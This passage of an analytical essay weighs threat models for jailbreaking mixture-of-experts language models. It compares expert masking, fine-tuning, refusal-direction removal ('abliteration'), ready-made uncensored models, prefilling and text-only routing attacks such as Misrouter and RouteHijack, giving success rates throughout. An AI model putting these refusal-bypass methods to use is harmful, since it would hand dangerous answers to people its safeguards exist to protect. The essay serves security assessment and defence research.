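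Documentation can also differ from what a service does. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users compared several GPT-5 models. Some requests for log-probabilities failed with an error message that reasoning models didn't support them, while GPT-5.1 returned some even though OpenAI hadn't announced the feature. One combination of settings produced a successful response without any log-probabilities. If a threat model depends on a setting, it's worth sending a test request to the exact model and service.

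### Text at the start of the reply

If a customer can write the first few words of the model's reply, the model will usually continue from them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* presented this as a useful feature, for example to skip introductory remarks or get an answer in a particular data format. It also lets an attacker write the opening words, where a model typically starts its refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling against Claude models, which didn't expose log-probabilities, and again reported a 100% success rate.

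Anthropic dropped prefilling in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, returns an error when a customer tries it. The release notes don't give a reason for removing prefilling or the sampling settings, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic did so because of attacks. Outsiders lose that access whatever the reason.

None of this protects an open-weight model that users run themselves, because they can write any part of the text that the model continues. A third-party host also effectively offers prefilling, documented or not, if it accepts one unstructured block of text, including the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

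Customers can also rewrite earlier parts of a conversation, since many APIs have them resend the whole exchange with each request. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a partial limit on this. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API returns an error by default if a customer changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced after it. The customer can still send the altered conversation by having the API drop that reasoning, but the model then has to continue without it.

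Some of the remaining settings also affect which tokens the model can produce. OpenAI lets customers require replies to fit a data format they define, and Anthropic still supports a similar feature on Opus 5.5. These formats are much less flexible than a token bias, but they belong on the list of exposed settings.

### Steering and routing

Activation steering has occasionally been available to customers. In late 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, launched an API that let customers strengthen or weaken features inside Meta's open-weight Llama models. Any paying customer of that service could change activations, so an attack that would require an insider at most companies would have required only an account.

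Neither of the two large closed-model providers documents anything comparable. OpenAI's list of request fields for chat completions has none that changes activations or chooses experts. Anthropic's release notes list dozens of new controls between February and August 2026, none of which acts on activations or routing. Third-party hosts write their own interfaces, so anyone assessing a hosted open-weight model has to check the host's list of fields.

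Operators have more choice. The serving software in *SafeStart* let them set how many experts run per token, but not which ones. Operators can steer a model with llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models, which can load a list of numbers and add them to the activations. An operator who wants masking can write it into open-source serving code, as in the routing papers' experiments. So the lack of a ready-made masking option protects customers from each other but barely slows down the host's engineer.

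### How a vulnerability record states access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws, gives computer security a standard way to record what access an attack needs. FIRST, a non-profit that supports security response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its official specification, currently version 4.0. Two CVSS fields correspond closely to the access list.

Attack Vector describes where the attacker has to be. The unofficial *Quick Reference Cheatsheet* explains its values as Network (exploitable from the internet), Adjacent (requires the same local network), Local (requires a command line on the machine) and Physical (requires the device itself). Privileges Required describes the rights the attacker needs before attempting the exploit (Rapid7, 2023). Its values are None (no account), Low (an ordinary user account) and High (an administrator's account).

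Applying these definitions to expert masking gives the following values. The closed-model rows assume a mixture-of-experts model.

| Deployment | Who can mask experts | Attack Vector | Privileges Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight model run by its user | The user | Local | High |
| Open-weight model on a third-party host | The host's engineer | Local | High |
| Closed model behind an API | The deployer's engineer | Local | High |
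| Closed model with a fine-tuning API | The deployer's engineer | Local | High |
| Any hosted model with a masking field (hypothetical) | Any customer | Network | Low |

An engineer who logs in from home still counts as Local, because she uses a command line on the server and cannot mask experts through the public service. The value High is debatable for the laptop user, because he may not need administrator rights on his computer if his ordinary account runs the model, but that account gives him full control of the model. A fine-tuning customer still cannot mask experts. If he removed refusals through training instead, that would be a separate flaw, with the values Network and Low.

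The two fields clearly separate an exposed setting from a hidden one, but they have the same values in all four real deployments, so they don't distinguish a person experimenting on his own laptop from an engineer who betrays her employer.

Part of the difficulty is that CVSS treats these fields as properties of the flaw. They are base metrics, which should stay "constant over time and across user environments", according to CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What's New in Version 4.0*. But the access needed for masking changes as soon as a host adds a masking option to its API. That host would need to use CVSS's separate environmental metrics, which let an organization adjust the base values to its own setup.

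The two fields are not enough to produce a score, because the base score also depends on how complex the attack is, what conditions it requires, whether another person has to take part, and how much damage it does. Damage is the hardest of these to fill in for masking.

### When the operator attacks his own copy

CVSS measures damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an engineer at the company hosting a model secretly masks experts, the system loses integrity because it no longer runs as the company intended. If someone masks experts in a model on his own laptop, all three losses are arguably zero, because the system leaks nothing, keeps working and does what its owner wants.

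Any harm would fall on other people, for instance if he used the answers to hurt someone. CVSS 4.0 does consider effects on a "subsequent system", which the Eclipse Foundation describes as a system other than the attacked one that the attack might also affect. That category covers a database reached through a compromised server, but not a person harmed with a model's answer, because a person isn't a computer system. CVSS also has a supplemental field for human safety, which comes closer, but FIRST's specification excludes supplemental fields from the final score.

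CVSS therefore suits the engineer who acts against her employer, but it poorly suits someone who attacks his own copy of the model. A low score for the laptop user would mean only that he hasn't harmed his own system, not that the model's answers are safe.

Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, lists te Lintelo and colleagues' attack in its public catalogue of attacks on language models. The entry, *MoE Expert Lobotomy*, has the identifier LMVD-33d52449, which Promptfoo notes is its own and not an official number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public register of software flaws. Promptfoo doesn't rate the attack's severity or assign it to a type of deployment, and it records no independent reproduction of the results.

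Leaving the severity blank is reasonable, since it would depend on who runs the model. The access field is less helpful because its wording, "White-box access to model or deployment internals", is as ambiguous as the "white-box" label in the papers. The entry also lists GPT-OSS-20B among the affected systems. If the school-software firm looked up its model there, it would find a reported success rate of up to 86.3% and the claim that attackers can "reliably bypass safety guardrails". The firm would learn that its own students can't do this only by asking its host which settings a request can change.

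## Test what the attack adds to powers the adversary already has

Someone who can mask experts usually controls the model in other ways. The host's engineer can load different weights, and a student with a laptop can delete GPT-OSS-20B and download another model. Before treating masking by either of them as a threat, it helps to ask what it lets them do that they couldn't already do. Windows developers have applied this test to bug reports for years.

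### Chen's test

*It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2010) describes a reported memory bug in a kernel driver that only an administrator could trigger. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows developer, agreed that Microsoft should fix the bug but said it was not a security bug, because an administrator already controls the machine and has easier ways to take it over.

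He has reused the title, a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, for many similar reports. A 2013 post covers a report that putting a file with a certain name in a certain directory would later force a reboot. Only administrators can write to that directory, and they can already shut the computer down. Chen's July 2026 post covers a report that an attacker could disable two security features by editing the Windows registry. Those registry entries exist to let administrators set the security policy, and nobody else can edit them. Chen compared the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

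The reasoning in all three posts goes like this:

1. The attack requires some privilege, P.
2. Anyone who has P can already bring about a certain result, R, by simpler means.
3. The attack brings about R and nothing else that the attacker wants.
4. Therefore the attack adds nothing for anyone who is able to carry it out.

In a 2024 post, Chen discussed a report from someone who had overwritten part of another program's memory, using a privilege that gives total control over that program. The person who filed the report explained that the overwrite was a stand-in for some other flaw that would let an attacker write to memory. Chen replied that the other flaw, if there is one, is the vulnerability. Routing papers that place their adversary in a compromised server similarly assume the compromise and then study what follows it.

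An attack that needs administrator rights isn't more useful because those rights are easy to get, though people sometimes call it realistic for that reason. Chen argues in a 2020 post that an attacker with administrator rights has already won, however he got them, and that the extra step is "just adding style points". If the rights are easy to get, the owner should worry more about how attackers get them.

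For expert masking, P is the ability to change the computation while the model runs, and R is a harmful answer. The access list settles step 1. Step 2 depends on what else the same person could do to get harmful answers and how well that would work. Step 3 depends on how one describes R, because many methods produce harmful answers, but fewer produce them from a model whose weights file still matches the developer's original.

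### Marginal gain

An administrator who tries to shut down a computer succeeds nearly every time, so Chen can give a yes-or-no verdict. The alternatives to masking succeed on only some requests, so the comparison needs a number. The marginal gain of a technique is

$$G = \max_{a \in T} S(a) - \max_{b \in N} S(b)$$

where T is the set of attacks that use the technique, N is the set of attacks that don't use it but are open to an adversary with the same access and the same goal, and S is the success rate. Both rates have to come from the same model, questions and judge. If G is zero or negative, Chen's conclusion holds as far as success rates go.

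Jiang and colleagues published enough results to work out an example. They compared F-SOUR, which searches for a separate route through the experts for each question, with five other attacks on JailbreakBench. Two of the five reach the target as ordinary prompts. TAP uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until the target complies. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and adjusts it until the target is likely to start with a compliant answer. Finding the string requires white-box access because GCG uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Once the attacker has the string, they only have to send text.

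The other three attacks act inside the model. SHIPS almost completely disables an attention head, a component that combines information across tokens. SAFEx and SteerMoE change which experts run.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixtral-8x7B | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen1.5-MoE | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| TAP (prompt) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
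| GCG (prompt) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| SHIPS (attention) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| SAFEx (routing) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| SteerMoE (routing) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| F-SOUR (routing) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Better of TAP and GCG | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| F-SOUR's gain over prompts | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

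An attacker who picks the better prompt attack for each model averages 0.56, so controlling the routing adds about 0.34. The largest gain is on OLMoE, which resists both prompt attacks. On the Qwen model, TAP alone comes within 11 points of F-SOUR. Someone who controls the running model could also use SHIPS, but that helps only on Mixtral and lowers the average gain from controlling the routing to 0.33.

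The attacks had unequal limits on trials. TAP kept at most four prompts per round and wrote four variations of each for ten rounds, so it tried at most 160 prompts per question. F-SOUR could make about 27,500 trials on a typical DeepSeek question if it used all five attempts. GCG had a similar limit of 500 steps with 64 candidates each, though each step also required computing gradients. With only one attempt, F-SOUR's success rate on DeepSeek falls from 0.94 to 0.85, which cuts its gain over TAP from 0.34 to 0.25. These results don't show how TAP would do with thousands of prompts.

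An attacker could also try both prompt attacks on every question and keep whichever answer worked. The published averages don't show how often TAP and GCG succeed on the same questions. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, their combined success rate would be 0.84 and F-SOUR's gain would shrink to 0.06. The real overlap is probably much larger, since some questions are hard for every attack, but F-SOUR's gain over the two attacks as Jiang and colleagues ran them is at most 0.34.

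What the attack adds depends as much on the adversary's goal as on his access. The fixed five-layer route, which uses the same experts for every question, averages 0.55, which is no improvement on prompts for someone who wants answers to his own questions. But someone who wants to change the answers a server gives other people doesn't write their prompts. His alternatives are methods such as swapping the weights or adding hidden instructions to every request, which Jiang and colleagues' table doesn't include.

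### Fine-tuning as the alternative

Prompts are also the wrong comparison for the student with the laptop, because he can change the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that malicious users can fine-tune an open-weight model for harmful uses and undo its earlier safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include malicious fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is already the standard worst case, a routing attack on an open-weight model adds to what he can already do only if it works better than fine-tuning, but Jiang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include fine-tuning.

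*RASET* does compare the two. Its threat model lets the attacker change parameters, and the attack retrains between five and eight experts while leaving the router alone. To choose them, it compares how much of the router's weight each expert receives on harmful and on ordinary requests:

$$s_i = A_i(\text{harmful}) - 0.5 \, A_i(\text{ordinary})$$

Here A_i is the average weight that expert i receives. Subtracting the second term excludes experts that are active all the time. The training then makes compliant openings more likely and refusals less likely, while penalising changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests. It alters between 0.12% of the parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.95% in GPT-OSS-20B.

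*RASET* measures success at three levels of strictness. At the loosest level, a classifier only has to judge the answer harmful. The middle level also requires the text to be readable and not repetitive. At the strictest level, GPT-4o must also give the answer at least 4 out of 5 for being specific and on topic. The table shows averages over five mixture-of-experts models, with the points lost on TruthfulQA and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

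| Attack | Harmful | Harmful and readable | Harmful, readable and specific | Lost on TruthfulQA | Lost on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFEx (routing) | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 18.7 | 24.5 |
| SteerMoE (routing) | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% | 5.9 | 10.9 |
| RASET (fine-tuning) | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% | 5.4 | 7.5 |

By the strictest measure, the marginal gain of these two routing attacks over fine-tuning is −37.6 points (12.9 minus 50.5). An attacker who could do either would get worse results by changing the routing than by fine-tuning. SteerMoE loses almost three quarters of its successes when the measure goes from loosest to strictest, which suggests that many of its "harmful" answers are of little use to anyone.

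*RASET* offers an explanation based on experiments in which the router's choices depended mostly on a request's topic and changed little when the model switched from refusing to complying. If refusals arise inside the experts that handle a topic, masking those experts also removes the model's best knowledge of that topic. In one of the paper's examples, a rerouted model answered a request for a weapon guide with a tutorial on flour bombs.

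The claim that fine-tuning does less damage to the model is weaker than the averages suggest. All five models score higher on MMLU under RASET than under SteerMoE, but on TruthfulQA RASET is only half a point ahead on average. On GPT-OSS-20B, RASET lowers the TruthfulQA score the most of the three attacks, from 77.5% to 70.9%, compared with 71.4% under SAFEx and 74.2% under SteerMoE. The MMLU test also used only 513 questions, so small differences between attacks on a single model could easily be due to chance.

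A bigger problem is that SAFEx and SteerMoE date from 2025, and later routing attacks are much stronger. On GPT-OSS-20B, the growing mask of te Lintelo and colleagues reached 86.3%, while RASET reached 67.5% at its loosest level. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, F-SOUR reached 94% and RASET 92.5%. Those figures come from different judges and at least partly different questions, so they don't show that either approach is better. Even the same attack can score very differently in different papers. Jiang and colleagues measured a 14% success rate for SteerMoE on OLMoE, and *RASET* measured 64.5% on a version of the same model. A marginal gain calculated across papers is therefore nearly useless. Someone would have to compare F-SOUR or the growing mask with fine-tuning on the same models, using the same judge.

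### Removing the refusal direction

An adversary can change the weights with less work than fine-tuning takes. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations controlled refusals in 13 chat models (recounted in Young, 2026, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*). To find the direction, they subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding the direction made the models refuse, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing.

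In the notation of a single activation vector x and a refusal direction r of length one, removal is

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), x′ is (0, 4), so the model keeps everything except the part that points towards refusal. An operator can do this during each forward pass at inference time, or build it into the weights once. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending against the technique, describes the weight edit as a single closed-form edit, which takes one calculation and no training. People call the edited models "abliterated".

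Young tested several descendants of the method on ten open-weight models, using 972 harmful prompts and an automatic judge of refusals. The simplest version works poorly on some newer models. Google's Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after it. A newer method that adjusts the weights by optimisation, without looking for a direction, cut the same model's refusal rate to 0.6%. On Qwen3.8-27B, however, an improved direction-based method did better, leaving 14.0% of the prompts refused, compared with 40.4% for the optimisation method. An attacker can try all the methods and keep the best result, so the formula for marginal gain takes a maximum over the alternatives.

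These results don't transfer directly to routing attacks. Young's main comparison covers only dense models, and a refusal rate isn't an attack success rate, since a model can stop refusing and still give useless answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, Young cites a report by the optimisation method's developer that the method works better than removing a direction, but that report came with the code and has had no published evaluation. Refusal removal is still the most important comparison for routing papers to include, because it takes little compute, it works on the same open-weight models, and the attacker can apply it with or without changing the weights file.

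### Models with the refusals already removed

The student doesn't have to edit anything himself, because thousands of uncensored models are already available to download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions, many of which run on consumer hardware. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which defined uncensored models differently, had earlier counted 11,598, with an average of 15,461 downloads each.

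Heretic, a program released in late 2025, reduced the work of making an uncensored model to a single command, according to 10a Labs, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Some published models refuse fewer harmful prompts than those a researcher made with the same kind of tool. Young's best edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0% of harmful prompts, while a version that someone had already published refused 1.4%. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. The published versions' average scores on capability tests stayed within a point of the unedited models' scores.

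Ready-made versions of mixture-of-experts models also exist. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two of them, based on Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with their originals. The edited models were more optimistic, betting on a rise more often than the originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. This matters to anyone relying on an abliterated model's judgement, but it would hardly deter someone who wants answers to harmful questions.

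Masking GPT-OSS-20B probably adds nothing worth worrying about to what the student can already do, because he can download a model that someone else has stripped of its refusals. Masking would help him only if he needed a particular model that had no good uncensored version, and if fine-tuning or refusal removal worked less well on that model than masking did.

### Where masking could still add something

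The engineer's case is less clear because she wants to change a model that other people rely on. People who object to Chen's test usually argue that an attacker in her position gains something extra from the attack, and each of these arguments depends on checkable facts.

Step 2 of the argument assumes that whoever can mask experts can also do something simpler, which can fail when access is partial. If a host let customers choose which experts to exclude, those customers still couldn't load new weights or change activations. Their only alternative would be prompts, so F-SOUR's 0.34 would be roughly the right kind of figure for them, though F-SOUR needs a separate mask for every token and layer. The usual reply is that no such service is known, and that code running inside the serving process can generally reach the weights too. To support the objection, someone would have to name a real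 deployment in which some party can change the routing and show what stops that party from changing anything else.

A host that checks only its stored weights would catch fine-tuning and ready-made models but miss masking. It would also miss an attacker who removed the refusal direction during the forward pass, or who loaded the approved file and then overwrote the weights in memory. Masking adds to the attacker's powers here only if it beats those methods. The only competing method of this kind in Jiang and colleagues' table is SHIPS, which averages 0.29 and makes DeepSeek-V2-Lite refuse more than before. A fair test would compare masking with refusal removal during inference on the same mixture-of-experts models. It would also help to know of a host that checks the file and prevents people who can edit the serving code from disabling the check.

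The history of Windows gives some support to Chen's critics on stealth. Microsoft sees no security boundary between an administrator and the kernel, but an administrator who gets into the kernel can hide from the software meant to catch him. TweakTown's *Microsoft responds to 'holy grail' of Windows vulnerabilities* reports a claim by Avast, a security company, that the Lazarus hacking group used a flaw of this type to install a rootkit, a program that conceals an intruder. If so, experienced attackers who already had administrator rights thought kernel access was worth the extra effort. SC Media reports a similar complaint from researchers at SafeBreach, who argued that Microsoft's definition ignores administrators who undermine the machine's security controls. Step 3 of the argument fails here because the attacker gets concealment as well as control.

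Whether masking is stealthy in the same way is an open question. It leaves a trace in the serving code but none in the weights file. It can also make the model worse. DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost more than a third of its accuracy on school mathematics under the fixed five-layer route. The damage from abliteration varies more. The best published models that Young examined lost almost nothing, but one of Young's own edits lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores on capability tests by an average of 21.4 points. Masking would therefore be harder to notice than abliteration for a company that monitors its weights files, but it might be easier to notice for one that monitors the quality of its answers. The routing experiments measure lost ability, but not whether anyone would spot the change. Testing that would take a blind trial in which the host uses its own monitoring to try to tell masked, abliterated and untouched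 servers apart.

The computation each attack needs is easier to estimate. Masking needs no training, but RASET's fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V2-Lite took only 147 minutes. Jiang and colleagues report that tailoring a route to one question on the same model took about 100 seconds, using a simpler search than F-SOUR that changed only one layer. If the hardware was comparable, fine-tuning takes less time in total after about 90 questions, because the attacker does it only once. A fixed mask also needs preparing only once, so it could require as little computation as fine-tuning. Refusal removal could too, since according to Young it takes a few hundred prompts and a single graphics processor, and downloading a model that has already been abliterated takes even less computation.

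The argument that masking takes fewer resources than fine-tuning is most plausible for very large models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters account for 41% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found, so an adversary who wants to use a much larger model might not find an uncensored version ready-made. Masking takes little more hardware than running the model, which the adversary would need to do anyway, while fine-tuning takes much more. The argument still lacks a comparison of everything each method requires, including preparation and skill, to get the same result on a model of that size.

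Finally, a defence can be worth having even after an attacker has got in. Chen doesn't dispute this. Replying to a reader under his 2024 post, he listed several secondary defences in Windows that limit the damage a flaw can do, and added that Microsoft still fixes the flaw itself. Microsoft classes such defences as "defense-in-depth" features. By default it doesn't patch ways around them, reasoning that an attacker needs some other flaw or trick to benefit, but it pays rewards for reports about some of these features and may strengthen them in later versions. Gabriel Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, finds Microsoft's position inconsistent with its conduct, because it says the line between administrator and kernel is not a boundary yet defends that line with driver signing, Secure Boot and a blocklist of vulnerable drivers.

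The value of a second layer of protection for a language model depends on how an intruder responds to it. A host that blocks expert masking gains nothing if the intruder can remove the refusal direction instead, just as successfully and quickly. The block is worthwhile if he has to spend days on a new method or do something that triggers an alarm. Evaluators can measure this by blocking masking and recording the best result that an attacker with the same access can still get.

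The owner of a system can also decide to turn a weak barrier into a real boundary. Windows has long shown a prompt before a program gets administrator rights. According to Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, the prompt turned out not to be a hard boundary, and Microsoft stopped treating ways around it as a priority. Microsoft later built a stronger feature, Administrator Protection, and fixed every way around it that a Project Zero researcher reported. A host could make a similar commitment by promising customers that no single engineer can change how the model runs. An engineer who then masked an expert would be crossing a boundary, even if she could have got the same answers from a model on her own laptop.

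## Check whether inputs or shared batches can produce the same effect

A student who uses the homework helper can only type text, so the masking results for GPT-OSS-20B don't apply to him. But the router computes its scores from that text. If he found wording that made the router skip the experts involved in refusals, he would get some of the effect that the host's engineer gets by masking them. This would help him more than masking helps her, because she can already swap the weights or remove the refusal direction and he can't. An attack that gives its original adversary no new abilities can therefore still matter if an outsider can produce the same internal state indirectly.

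An outsider could try to produce the same effect through the wording of his own requests. He could also try it through shared batches, in which the server processes several customers' requests together.

### Preparing prompts on a public model

Misrouter, the attack by Fei and colleagues, relies on a surrogate, an open model similar enough to the target to practise on. The attacker runs the surrogate on his own hardware, where he can see how each change of wording affects the router. He then sends the finished prompt to the hosted service and sees only the answer. He needs to read the surrogate's internal values while preparing the attack, but only needs an ordinary account to use it on the live target.

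The preparation sorts experts into three groups: those that run most on plain harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, those that run most on text that already contains a harmful answer, and those that run most on ordinary questions. Misrouter looks for wording that steers the router away from the first group and towards the other two. It includes the third group to keep the answers coherent. When Fei and colleagues masked the top 10% of experts in the third group, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 60.3% to 40.3%.

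They expect routing to transfer between models better than whole outputs do. GCG, the older attack, tunes a string of tokens until a compliant answer becomes likely. It depends on the exact probabilities the surrogate gives to particular words, and everything in the model affects those. Routing is a smaller decision. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's router picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer, while the whole model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000.

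This is plausible for a model fine-tuned from the surrogate, because it starts with the same experts and routers. It is less obvious for a model trained separately, perhaps with a different number of experts, since an expert in one model may not have a counterpart in the other.

Fei and colleagues tested three settings, which differ in how the surrogate relates to the target. In the white-box setting, the surrogate and target are the same model, which is realistic when a host serves public weights. In the gray-box setting, the target is a fine-tuned version of the surrogate. In the black-box setting, the target is a commercial service and the surrogate is an open model from the same developer, such as GPT-OSS-20B for GPT-4o mini.

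They compared Misrouter with GCG and three collections of hand-designed prompts. One of these, FFA, asks the model for a deliberately false procedure, but the model often gives a correct one instead. They also tested Misrouter combined with FFA. The table averages their published results over six models in each setting. The last row assumes an attacker who picks the best of the four older attacks for each model and question set.

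| Attack | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| GCG | 30% | 29% | under 1% |
| FFA | 35% | 47% | 35% |
| Misrouter | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| Misrouter with FFA | 58% | 69% | 40% |
| Best older attack for each model | 47% | 54% | 38% |

### How much of the success comes from routing

The paper's main claim about commercial services is that the combined attack raises the average success rate from 20.8% to 39.7%. The 20.8% is an average over the four older attacks, and GCG's near-zero results pull it down. FFA alone reaches 35%, so adding Misrouter to it gains about 5 points. The gain is about 2 points over an attacker who picks the best older attack for each service. The published percentages fit test sets of 50 and 60 questions, so 2 points is roughly one question per set.

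The gain varies by model and request set. On GPT-4o mini, adding Misrouter raised FFA's success rate from 2% to 18% on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a second set, the rate stayed at 5%, below the 11.7% of another older attack. On Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-V3, FFA already succeeded on 83% to 96% of requests, which left little room for improvement.

Fei and colleagues list Phi-4 among their mixture-of-experts services, but Microsoft describes it as a dense model, which has no router. The combined attack still raised the AdvBench success rate on Phi-4 from 0% to 10%. That gain can't have come from a change in the target's routing.

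The researchers couldn't observe routing on any of the commercial services, so they offer routing transfer only as a possible explanation. They also didn't combine FFA with a string tuned by GCG alone, so the 5 points could come from adding almost any optimised string.

The evidence for routing is better on models they could inspect. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they compared prompts tuned for different goals:

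| Goal of the prompt | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant answer only | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| Routing only | 36.0% | 21.7% |
| Routing first, then both | 96.0% | 80.0% |

Here, targeting routing adds 17 to 20 points to the success rate of a search that already aims for a compliant answer, but targeting routing alone does much worse than that search. Shifting routing in the desired direction also doesn't guarantee success. One hand-designed attack shifted Qwen1.5-MoE's routing further in that direction than Misrouter did, but succeeded on only 40% of AdvBench requests. On GPT-OSS-20B, the routing measure differed by less than 1% between GCG (18.48) and Misrouter (18.34), but the success rate was 0% for GCG and 24.0% for Misrouter.

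The judge adds some uncertainty to all these rates. Fei and colleagues say they count only answers with enough harmful information, but their judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labels answers safe or unsafe and doesn't check whether a procedure would work. This matters most for FFA, because its prompts ask for a procedure that wouldn't work.

The white-box setting is the relevant one for the homework helper because the host serves public weights that any student can download and practise on. On GPT-OSS-20B, Misrouter reached 24.0% on AdvBench and 11.7% on StrongREJECT, while the best older attacks reached 2.0% and 3.3%. Adding FFA lowered Misrouter's scores to 10.0% and 6.7%. A real helper would also have the school-software firm's own instructions and perhaps a filter on its answers, so a student might have less success than these results suggest.

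Fei and colleagues tested two defences against Misrouter on Qwen1.5-MoE. Extra safety training for the experts that harmful requests rarely reach cut the attack's success rate from 96.0% to 30.0% on AdvBench and from 80.0% to 26.7% on StrongREJECT. Raising the router's scores for the experts linked to refusals cut it to 44.0% and 41.7%, respectively. They describe both defences as ineffective, which seems inconsistent with reductions of about half to two thirds. They argue more convincingly that the first defence takes a lot of training and the second makes the model less useful, but they give no figures for either drawback.

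### RouteHijack

In *RouteHijack*, Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates for a similar attack. They tune a single string of text that an attacker can add to any harmful request. The attacker needs full access to a model to prepare the string, but only text access to the target. In the main tests, however, they attacked the same model they had used to prepare the string, so the results should be compared with those from Misrouter's white-box setting.

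Across seven open-weight models, the average success rate rose from 7.1% to 69.3%. The rate was highest on DeepSeek-MoE-16B (89.1%) and Qwen1.5-MoE (87.2%), reached 75.1% on Mixtral, and was lowest on Phi-3.5-MoE (34.7%). Te Lintelo and colleagues' masks were also least effective on Phi-3.5-MoE, and both papers suggest that the experts it uses for refusals also do general language work.

Xu and colleagues find the relevant experts by giving the model a harmful question followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer. They count which experts run on the response and ignore the question's tokens, so the topic can't distort the comparison. When they instead chose experts by activity on the prompt, the average success rate was only 30.5%.

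Five of the seven models also appear in Misrouter's white-box tests, and both papers use StrongREJECT.

| Model | Misrouter | Misrouter with FFA | RouteHijack | RouteHijack without its penalty on refusal words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.0% | 13.3% | 70.6% | 30.3% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 50.0% | 68.3% | 34.7% | 17.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.7% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 80.0% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 47.8% |
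| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 63.3% | 93.3% | 89.1% | 40.9% |

The papers disagree most about Qwen3, where their rates differ by 65 points. Xu and colleagues used 313 questions and had people check doubtful verdicts, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to attribute confidently to those differences in method. Neither paper tests the other's attack.

The last column shows that RouteHijack also doesn't work through routing alone. The search for the string penalises typical refusal words at the start of the answer, and without this penalty the average success rate over all seven models drops to 29.1%. On Hunyuan-A13B, the string slightly increased the probability of the refusal experts at the end of the prompt instead of lowering it, yet the attack still succeeded on 72.2% of requests, compared with 17.8% without the penalty. But routing clearly matters on the other models.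 When Xu and colleagues dropped the goal of avoiding refusal experts, the average fell to 7.1%, and most models mainly produced disordered or irrelevant text.

They also ran two tampering attacks on the same models and questions. SAFEx averaged 33.3% and SteerMoE 17.0%, both far below RouteHijack. If these results hold up, an outsider who can only send text can do better than an insider using either method. The comparison leaves out the stronger routing attacks of 2026, such as F-SOUR and the growing mask, so it doesn't show that text attacks beat tampering in general.

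The string also worked on related models that Xu and colleagues hadn't used to prepare it. Across five such models, it raised the average success rate from 27.7% to 61.2%. One of the five already answered 88.9% of harmful requests before the attack. Without that model, the average rose from about 12% to 53%. Among the other four, the gain was smallest on notux, a version of Mixtral that its developers had tuned to human preferences, where the rate rose from 23.9% to 41.7%. On a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers, the rate rose from 0.6% to 27.8%. On three further models that accept images, an image of the request and the string together raised the average from 2.5% to 38.7%.

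GateBreaker's neurons also carried over from an open model to its descendants, but using them required control of the running model. RouteHijack's string and Misrouter's gray-box prompts carry over too, but using them only requires sending text to the model.

Fei and colleagues believe that Misrouter is the first study of input-only attacks that exploit routing in remotely hosted services. RouteHijack, by Xu and colleagues, came out slightly earlier, though both papers date from May 2026. RouteHijack didn't include tests on a commercial service, so Misrouter's claim holds only because of the words "remotely hosted". The evidence for routing is also weakest in the tests on commercial services.

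### Sharing a batch with other customers

In a dense model, the requests that a server processes together in a batch don't affect each other's results. They can in a mixture-of-experts model if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from the whole batch. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, set the limit at

$$K = \frac{B \times L \times \gamma}{N}$$

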